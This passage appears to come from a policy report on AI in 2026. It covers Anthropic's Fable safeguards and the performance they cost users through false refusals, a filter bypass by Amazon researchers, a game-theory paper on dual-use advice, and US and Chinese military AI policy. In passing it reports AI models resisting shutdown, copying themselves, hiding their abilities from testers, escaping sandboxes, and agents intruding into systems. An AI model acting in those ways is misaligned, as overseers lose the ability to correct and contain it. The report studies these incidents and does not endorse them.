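Benchmarks give a better idea of how much performance users lost. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing. A drop this large suggests that blocked questions counted as wrong, since Opus 4.8 could have answered many of them.

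The loss was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, where blocked tasks were diverted to the weaker model. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the filters diverted roughly 15% of the tasks and lowered the total by less than a percentage point. This comparison is imperfect because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

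Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September models, are the same model with different safeguards, which allows a cleaner comparison. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable's stricter safeguards therefore appear to lower its score by about 5 percentage points, even though Opus 4.8 completes the cybersecurity tasks they block.

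### The shutdown in June

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on both new models. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

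Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed little of value to attackers. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it was right to make the comparison, because a filter offers no protection if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

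The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, users lost some performance for very little security. The suspension had taken the model away from defenders as well as attackers. Stokel-Walker (2026) highlighted this dilemma in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* while the suspension was still in force.

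An outside bounty programme tested the original filters for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic says that making any model completely immune is probably impossible, and aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

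### Fewer false refusals, and how Anthropic got them

Anthropic narrowed the filters in three steps.

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August | More precise biology rules | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted |
| September | Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws, and its filters are more precise | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer requests blocked in early tests |

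The August improvement came mostly from sorting harmless requests from dangerous ones more accurately. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The new filter still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. If it catches dangerous requests as well as the launch version did, the launch version sacrificed usefulness unnecessarily, like design C in the dental example. Anthropic knew at launch that the filter was too broad, but narrowing it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

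The September figure reflects both better sorting and a looser policy. Anthropic now let Fable 5.1 search for flaws, though not write exploits, and a filter that permits more will interrupt less even if it is no more accurate. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in the new filters. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the November safeguards were as strong as those in the previous model.

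Customers gave Anthropic a reason to narrow its filters quickly. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, says his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. As in the race models, competition pushes developers towards narrower filters, whether or not these are as safe as the broader ones.

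### A proof that helping defenders can mean helping attackers

A filter determines whether a model answers a request. A smarter model might instead find an answer that helps honest users but is useless to attackers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when this is possible.

In the paper's main model, an AI advises a defender and an attacker who are playing a zero-sum game, in which whatever one loses the other gains. Both players know the rules and the payoffs, but the game may be too large for them to work out how to play. The AI can work this out, but it can't distinguish the defender from the attacker, so its advice has to be available to both.

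For example, a hospital can guard either its patient records or its booking system each night, and an attacker chooses one to attack. The table gives the hospital's loss.

| | Attack records | Attack bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Guard records | 0 | 1 |
| Guard bookings | 3 | 0 |

The hospital does best by guarding the records on three-quarters of nights, chosen at random. Its average loss is then 0.75, whichever system the attacker chooses. The attacker does best by attacking the records on a quarter of nights, also chosen at random, which causes an average loss of 0.75 whatever the hospital does.

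This calculation is easy with two systems, but with thousands the hard part is finding out which options a good plan uses. The hospital's plan reveals most of this, because it shows which defences are worth using and lets the attacker check which attacks do best against them. The attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations. In the example, if *q* is the share of nights on which the attacker targets the records, the equation is 3*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* is a quarter.

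Mattsson and colleagues proved that this shortcut exists in almost every two-player zero-sum game. It follows that no AI can meet all three of these conditions:

- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the defender learns enough to work out her best plan.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to work out his.
- **No situational awareness:** the AI gives the same advice to both, because it can't tell them apart.

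The proof assumes that the attacker can do any calculation the defender can, and can also solve linear equations. It matters in practice only if the attacker could not find his plan alone. That requires some of these games to be fundamentally harder to solve than linear equations, which computer scientists believe but have not proved.

The theorem requires perfect help, but an AI would satisfy its condition on harm by keeping the attacker ignorant in a single game. The theorem therefore rules out perfect help without full harm, but doesn't show how much safety an AI could gain by being slightly less helpful. "Harm" here means only that the attacker learns his best plan. A hospital that follows its own best plan still loses no more than 0.75 on average, however much the attacker knows. Public advice most endangers those who don't act on it, such as a hospital that hasn't installed a security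 update.

### Telling only what helps the defender

In the paper's second model, the AI has knowledge instead of computing power, and selective release can work. Suppose there are four equally likely situations. In A and B, only the defender's choice affects the result, and in C and D, only the attacker's does. The side whose choice matters can guarantee a win if it knows which situation it is in, and otherwise has an even chance.

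| What the AI reveals to both | Defender's chance of winning in A or B | In C or D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| The situation, but only if it is A or B | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The last policy in the game gives the defender all the useful information and the attacker none. Fable 5.1's rule of finding flaws but not writing exploits is roughly similar, but skilled attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the update that fixes it. Anthropic still allows searches for many flaws because it believes defenders gain more from such reports than attackers do.

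Selective release does not always help. In one of the paper's other games, the AI can publicly prove that a well-protected defender is strong, which deters attackers. But attackers then conclude that any defender without such proof is weak and attack it harder. The average payoff for defenders drops from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. Defenders would do better on average if the AI could commit to staying silent, but once it knows that a particular defender is strong, it has an incentive to reveal this.

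### Knowing the user

The theorem no longer applies if the AI can advise the defender privately. In another of the games, two players search two places for a treasure. Advice that both hear leaves the defender's average payoff at 0.5, while private advice to her raises it to 0.75. Mattsson and colleagues name vetting users as one way to keep the advice private.

Anthropic expanded its vetting scheme in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, all of which include Mythos models.

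| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 | None set |

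Vetting moves the burden from every request to a single application, but it still excludes some honest people. A freelance tester can't get Red Team access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Applicants have to prove their identity, and most must let Anthropic retain their data. Approved users may still run into false refusals.

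The scheme makes it harder for attackers to pose as defenders. Mattsson and colleagues warn that an attacker will keep up a disguise if the advice is worth more than the effort, so vetting is limited by what the company can verify. The scheme also gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts, so Anthropic requires stronger login security and short-lived access keys.

According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations in June, when Anthropic had not yet set a date for its own formal scheme. The vetting determines who gets access to OpenAI models that could speed up defensive work. Both companies therefore decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and in September only a set of American organisations could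 use Mythos 5.1. A hospital outside the United States had to defend itself with a weaker model, although its attackers could be anywhere.

### Steering by builders and by attackers

Filters and vetting depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. They would matter less if a model could refuse attackers by itself. But a model's builders need to be able to change its behaviour, for example to make it stop or refuse, and attackers try to change it too. For safety, the builders must be able to reliably get the behaviour they want (high authorised steerability), and for security, nobody else should be able to make the model do what the builders have forbidden (low unauthorised steerability).

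Builders can often make a model safer with the same methods that attackers use to make it more dangerous. In a test of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a short addition to the prompt changed how often the model showed tendencies such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. The rate was 81.69% when the addition encouraged such behaviour and 2.82% when it discouraged it.

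A company that hosts its own model can, to some extent, steer it while preventing criminals from doing so. Only the company can retrain the model, and it can monitor requests, update its filters and close accounts. Anyone can download the numerical weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of these powers over the copies. Any method that lets honest users steer their copies also works for criminals. A user can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

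The lack of outside control that makes misuse of open-weight models hard to stop also has advantages. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and continue using it if a government or company withdraws a hosted model, as happened to Fable 5 in June.

The developer of an open-weight model could try to leave out hacking ability, but that would probably make the model worse at programming. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. The developer could also delay releasing the weights until defenders have used a hosted version to repair the most serious flaws. That would protect only systems whose owners install the repairs, and only if no other developer publishes a similar model first. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it said such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

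## United States military policy in 2026: speed ahead of assurance

In January 2026, the Pentagon told its staff to prepare to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. In June, President Trump ordered that no company should be able to withdraw a model the armed forces depend on. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, which require human judgement and realistic testing, were due for revision by early September, but no revised version appears to be public.

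### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US military's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive classifies weapons mainly by what the operator still decides, and much less by how advanced the technology is.

| Category | What the operator does |
|---|---|
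| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target or a specific group of targets, which the weapon then engages |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches while the weapon selects and engages targets, and can stop it |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets without further help |

The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, although many news reports say it does. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, they can do this by deciding in advance where, when and why to use a weapon, and do not have to control it by hand. A commander might therefore meet the standard without seeing the target, for example by sending a drone to attack any radar in an area that holds only enemy radars.

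American officials deliberately left the "appropriate" level of human judgement vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which they explained that the right level depends on the circumstances. The vagueness lets one rule cover both a missile interceptor and a patrol drone, but makes it hard for an outsider to show that a commander has broken it.

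The testing requirements are more exact. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires developers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for input, which is a simple form of runtime assurance. Operators need a clear display of what the system is doing and clear steps for switching its functions on and off. Both could have helped Patriot crews in 2003, when a director seems to have lost track of his batteries' firing mode.

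An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before it enters service. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, and Patriot's automatic mode appears to qualify. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

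It is hard to say how much delay these rules have caused. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. Congress has since required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of such weapons, so its defence committees should know more than the public.

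### Controls that an order can remove

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous depends on what it is allowed to do as well as what it is built to do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as operating under human supervision. However, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision to attack. The military is therefore using the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could be used as an autonomous one.

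This kind of control is easy to add, since it needs little beyond a link to the operator and the seconds the decision takes. It is just as easy to remove, because a commander under pressure would need only a change in procedure, not a new design. The written policy therefore matters more than it would if the hardware enforced the limit.

The policy is least clear about what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a scenario in which an officer approves an attack on such a formation, but the tanks scatter during the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives. The swarm could search the area for individual tanks, but software would then decide which tanks belonged to the group the officer chose. If it chose wrongly, the officer's responsibility would be uncertain.

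### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sent military leaders a strategy for an "AI-first" force. In the memo from the Department of War (2026), the Defense Department's secondary name since September 2025, he describes military AI as a race and asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk. Race models predict this judgement when rivals are close and hostile, but they do not show that the United States is in such a race.

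Several orders turn the judgement into practice:

- Officials must arrange with AI companies for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and must make this a primary criterion in choosing future models.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute.
- Officials must measure how fast the main projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the figures for use and effect.
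- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

The memo lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", alongside hiring, contracting and data sharing. The board therefore seems able to waive a test that only Pentagon policy requires, though the memo does not explicitly say so. Directive 3000.09 is itself Pentagon policy, although it has its own waiver procedure for senior reviews. A law for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver issued under the directive, but it is unclear whether this requirement would cover a waiver from the new board.

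The choice of measurements may matter as much as the waivers. The memo does not require officials to measure errors, unless they count them under "mission impact". A manager whose budget depends on heavy use has an incentive to release a system early rather than spend a month looking for rare failures. Hegseth says the force will learn from use, with feedback "within days not years". Learning this way works best when mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to undo.

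The seven priority projects differ greatly in how much harm an error could do. One gives AI models to three million civilian and military staff, many of whom will presumably use them for office work. Another develops agents for tasks that run from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Choosing the wrong target can kill people, whereas a bad paragraph in a report wastes a few minutes of someone's time. The balance between speed and testing should therefore differ between the two projects, but the memo favors speed equally in both.

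### How much testing fits into 30 days

A short deadline limits how many trials testers can run, and therefore how low a failure rate they can demonstrate. If a system passes all *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Trials per day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
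| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 2,000 |

The last row matches the rough rate at which Patriot engaged friendly flights in 2003, which was still too high for that war. Nobody can run 2,000 live exercises a day, but a computer can easily run that many simulated trials, and one of the January projects aims to speed up military simulation. Simulated trials are less informative, however, if they all share a mistaken assumption about how an enemy will behave.

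The 30-day rule requires officials to make rapid deployment possible, but it does not require them to switch every unit to every new model. They could try a new model in offices first and keep an older one in targeting software until testers have finished. Speed and testing conflict seriously only if a new model goes into a weapon. The Congressional Research Service reads Directive 3000.09 as requiring new testing after any change to how a weapon operates, including a change caused by machine learning.

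Quick updates can also improve control. Mythos 5.2 overstepped far less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests, so a unit that waited a year for the newer model could have spent that year using the one that overstepped more. But newer models do not always behave better, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, though it caught that problem before release. A military that counts its deployment deadline from the release date relies heavily on the developer's own tests.

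### NSPM-11: faster adoption and stricter control

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents speed and control as parts of one programme to give the armed forces the most advanced AI systems and ensure that they use them responsibly. The memorandum has four "pillars": adopting AI faster, adapting commercial technology, assuring that it works, and holding people accountable for its use.

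The White House memorandum requires all adopted systems to be designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must apply "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. By contrast, in January Hegseth mentioned testing only as a place to look for obstacles. A presidential memorandum also outranks a departmental one, and agencies must bring their policies into line with it.

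Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the change as a real move towards caution. He attributes it partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their guardrails, and partly to disputes about the role of private companies. The policy text gives him some support, but it still requires agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and remove "unnecessary barriers". The public text doesn't explain how to decide which tests are unnecessary. It also defines the four required qualities without setting thresholds, so an official can call a targeting program reliable whether it fails once in 100 uses or once in 100,000.

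The timetable also made the revised weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, due before standard methods for testing AI. The directive was due within 90 days, on 3 September, and the methods were due for White House review on 3 October, so the officials revising the directive could not count on having them. The memorandum includes an AI test range in a plan for computing resources, subject to available funding. It also defines "AI incident response" as how agencies detect, analyse and repair failures, but the public text never uses the term again, though a classified annex may.

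According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Biden administration had sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, while the new approach tests them in-house and writes assurance into contracts. In-house testers can see secret missions and data that a civilian body can't, which should make their trials more realistic. But they also work for an organisation whose leaders want rapid deployment, so testers who report bad results need some protection.

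### The directive that has not appeared

Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that rapid changes to the directive could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

In late July Just Security described the revision as still pending. The September deadline passed, and there is no sign of a public text as of early December. The Pentagon may have finished a version without publishing it. By law, it must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons, but it does not have to inform the public. Until a new text appears, the public cannot know whether the revision keeps the requirements for human judgement and realistic testing.

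Congress could write some of the requirements into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on one attempt. If such rules became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them, because it can waive only requirements not set by statute.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should have its first working capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January. The command needs new legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

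A single command could improve assurance, since one headquarters can impose common tests more easily than several separate programmes can. It could also spread mistakes more widely. The outcome may depend on whether the revised directive is issued before the command has established its practices.

### Claude, Maven and the war in Iran

The war in Iran gave the military a chance to use AI in earnest, but there is little public evidence of how well it performed. Just Security writes that AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after weapons are fired. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports, citing other media, that American planners used the Maven Smart System, based on Anthropic's Claude, to select targets.

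Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in how the American military looks. Its article also calls Maven a flight-control platform, an odd description of software that helps planners choose targets. The report is plausible, but it is not strong evidence of what Claude did. Neither account gives the number of targets the system proposed, how many of those the military struck or how often the system was wrong.

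| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI helped with steps around strikes in Iran | Just Security states it, without figures |
| Planners used Maven with Claude to select targets | Sputnik, repeating other media |
| A person approved every strike | An inference from the rules, not a record of what people did |
| AI made the strikes more accurate, or less | Neither account gives evidence |

The same Sputnik article draws on media reports about internal Pentagon documents to describe a revised American doctrine for choosing targets. People initiate actions under current rules, but the new doctrine allows for a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It also warns that the speed of future wars might require full autonomy. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the changes came from years of study.

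If planners did use Claude this way, the most important rules may not have covered it. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fit. Anthropic's disputed limits concerned fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, so they would not apply to software that proposes foreign targets for a person to approve.

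Human approval would still be a weak control if the software produced targets faster than people could examine them. In an example with invented numbers, ten analysts each work ten hours a day and the system proposes 500 targets a day, so each target gets 12 minutes of attention. If 2% of the targets are wrong and the analysts catch 80% of those errors, two bad targets get through. If the system then proposes 1,000 targets a day, each gets six minutes. At the same error rate, 20 are wrong, and if the hurried analysts catch only half, ten get through. Output has doubled and the number of errors that get through has risen fivefold, even though a person still approves every target.

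A count of targets or strikes is therefore weak evidence by itself of whether AI made the campaign better or worse. Judging that would also require knowing how long people spent on each target, how many they rejected, and what a later check found the weapons had hit.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over two contract limits. Anthropic did not want the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the January strategy required contracts to allow any lawful use. According to Arms Control Today, the company rejected changes that would have removed its safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the company's limits on 27 February.

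Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI, and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Klare writes that this essentially barred the company from federal contracts, though many agencies continued to use Claude in some form.

Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than the military's policy. Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon field a fully autonomous weapon after testing and review, whereas the contract would have barred the use of Claude in such a weapon even if the weapon passed. The Pentagon could fairly object that a supplier was overriding a decision that belongs to elected leaders and the officers under them. Anthropic could reply that "lawful" is a weak standard when few laws deal with AI weapons, and that a company may choose what it sells.

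NSPM-11 goes further than contract terms by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, to the extent the law allows, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects the memorandum directly to the dispute.

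A sound security argument supports this demand. If a company can switch off a model from its own offices, an enemy who breaks into those offices might be able to do the same, and a court order or a billing mistake could also shut the model off. A commander who can't count on a system during a battle has to plan without it.

But the same off switch can also be a safeguard, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may need to restrict a model quickly, and waiting for government approval could lead to deaths. It is also unclear whether the order covers refusals that the developer has trained into a model. A refusal to help with a particular attack in effect prevents the model's use for that task, even on a military computer with no connection to the developer.

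The courts have so far split on the designation. In August a federal court in California found that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

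The two decisions concern different laws, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The appeals court's reasoning matters more to other companies, because any developer that hosts, updates or filters its models can influence them.

The dispute also shows the Pentagon giving up performance to get control. Its January strategy called for the "latest and greatest" models, yet the Pentagon tried to cut off a leading developer for wanting a say in how its models were used. Having several suppliers limits the loss. Hegseth's memo also requires designs that let the military replace a component without the main contractor's help. The Pentagon gave up little if it can replace Claude quickly, but the loss could be large if other software relies on Claude. Agencies' continued use of Claude suggests that replacing it was not simple everywhere.

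### Who should be able to stop the system

The official definition of controllability does not specify who should have control, so a developer, an officer and a judge could each claim it.

| Who can stop the system | What this guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Reckless or unlawful use by the customer | An error, a commercial motive or a hacker disables the system in a battle |
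| The commander | Malfunctions, and interference by the developer | The commander gives the harmful order |
| Courts and Congress | Abuse by the executive | They usually act slowly, and may not know what happened |

NSPM-11 removes the developer's power to interfere and makes commanders responsible for lawful use. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the memorandum leaves open who decides what the limits are: the developer, the executive branch under its own reading of the law, the courts or Congress. This omission matters most when the government itself is accused of exceeding those limits.

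Forethought, a research organisation, argues that a force that perfectly obeys its top command has a single point of failure, because a bad order from the top, or a forged one from an intruder, would direct the whole force. Human forces have some protection because their orders pass through many people, who can object, delay or refuse.

Suppose an unlawful order needs ten people to carry it out, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 11%. If AI systems that always obey take over nine of the ten jobs, that chance rises to 80%. Real soldiers do not decide independently, and whole units have carried out terrible orders, so this example overstates the protection. It still shows how replacing people can remove a safeguard that was never designed by engineers and would not be measured by reliability tests.

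This does not mean that Anthropic or any other developer should supply the missing refusals. If every military system ran on one company's model, a refusal by that model would also stop them all at once, and a company's executives answer to fewer people than a president does. Splitting authority would address the problem more directly. The most dangerous actions could require approval from two officers with separate communication links, and inspectors outside the chain of command could keep the logs. Both measures take time, so they suit decisions made over hours better than missile defence.

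### The case for speed

Drones provide the strongest argument for giving machines more autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities. Most uncrewed systems still need a constant link to an operator. CSIS considers this their critical weakness, because an enemy can defeat a drone by breaking the link.

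Suppose, again with invented figures, that jamming cuts off 70 of every 100 drones. If 80% of the other 30 hit their targets, the attack scores 24 hits. If drones that can finish the attack without an operator hit their targets half the time, the attack scores 50 hits even with every link cut. But suppose three of the autonomous drones also hit something they should not. A commander might accept that risk against warships far out at sea, but near a town or friendly troops, three wrong strikes could outweigh 26 extra hits. Testers therefore have to establish the error rate before anyone can decide where to allow autonomy.

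Rivals are not waiting for such evidence. Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025, and Just Security cites reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. American officials have said that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. They have also argued, in a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that automated targeting can strike more accurately and harm fewer civilians. If they are right, delay would also harm civilians.

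These arguments support autonomy more clearly than they support light testing. A jammed drone needs software that works without an operator, and that software needs more testing than a remote-controlled drone's because nobody can correct it in flight. Faster purchasing is easier to defend, because spending years approving a contract adds no safety unless someone uses the time to run tests.

### The critics, and what would settle the argument

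A government can reject a supplier's veto because it wants to build fully autonomous weapons, or because it does not want any supplier to have a veto. Human Rights Watch therefore goes further than the evidence when it treats the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. The January memo is a better reason for concern because it lists testing among the things that may need to be removed.

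EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties in NSPM-11. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance, but this adds little protection where the surveillance critics fear is already legal. Anthropic's contract would have provided separate protection, but only for its own model.

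If ARI is right that an unreliable weapon is not a capable one, the military will see from its own results that putting speed ahead of assurance was a mistake, though it is unclear how many failures that will take. The Army's experience with Patriot shows that using a weapon does not guarantee that an organisation learns from it.

Congress should already learn through required reporting which autonomous weapons received waivers from full review. Its committees could then ask whether those weapons failed more often than fully reviewed ones. A higher failure rate would not by itself show that the waivers caused the failures, because the Pentagon grants waivers for urgent needs, and urgent missions may be harder than others.

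Another useful test would measure the benefit of the 30-day rule. Two groups of planners could do the same exercises, one with a model released a month ago and the other with a thoroughly tested model that is six months older. Judges who did not know which model each group had used would count the good plans and the serious errors. If the newer model helped only slightly, the military would lose little by waiting. If it found many more real threats without making more mistakes, the case for Hegseth's preference for speed would look much stronger, at least for that kind of work.

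## China: controllability as an official requirement

Chinese officials want both rapid adoption of AI and firm control of it. They usually say that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", and they promise to give equal weight to development and security. "Controllable" can mean that people are able to stop a system, that the state decides what it may tell the public, or that no foreign supplier can cut it off. China's binding rules enforce control over content most strictly. The ability to stop a system appears mainly in guidance and diplomatic statements.

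### The official formula

In October 2023, President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, quotes the initiative's call to keep improving AI's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. Officials and state media have since repeated versions of the phrase.

The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese promise of *anquan* may concern accidents, attacks or both. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national testing standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, uses "security" in its English title. Its American translators mostly chose "safety" because the text deals more with unforeseen problems than with deliberate sabotage.

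The official balance between development and security also favors development. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, calls innovation the "first priority" and risk prevention the starting point and goal of governance. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice.

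### Three meanings of "controllable"

| Meaning | What it requires | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can monitor, interrupt and stop a system | A malfunction, or a model that resists |
| Content control | A system does not produce material the state forbids | Users who see or spread the material |
| Independence | China can keep using and repairing its technology | A foreign government or supplier |

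Only human control matches the usual engineering meaning of controllability. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Xi called for it in July 2026, saying that AI should "always remain under human control". Framework 3.0 describes reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of isolation to improve their scores.

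Content control is one way the state steers AI systems. The testing standard lists 31 risks in training data and model answers, beginning with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The list also covers non-political risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable medical information.

Chinese officials often use the phrase *zizhu kekong*, roughly "self-reliant and controllable". Self-reliance is a matter of security because it protects availability. Framework 3.0 warns that some countries use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. The American government had a similar worry when it demanded that no company be able to withdraw a military AI model.

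These aims can conflict in the choice between closed and open-weight models. Framework 3.0 criticises closed models because outsiders can't inspect or adjust their safeguards, and open-weight ones because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can update every copy.

Two incidents in 2026 illustrate the choice. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, after more restricted American models proved less useful. In August another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a British test sandbox. The investigators benefited from a model free of an American supplier's restrictions, but that freedom would not have helped anyone contain Kimi K3.

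### The 2023 rules for generative AI

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They hold providers responsible for illegal content and require some of them to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with regulators. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had published a much stricter draft in April.

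| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
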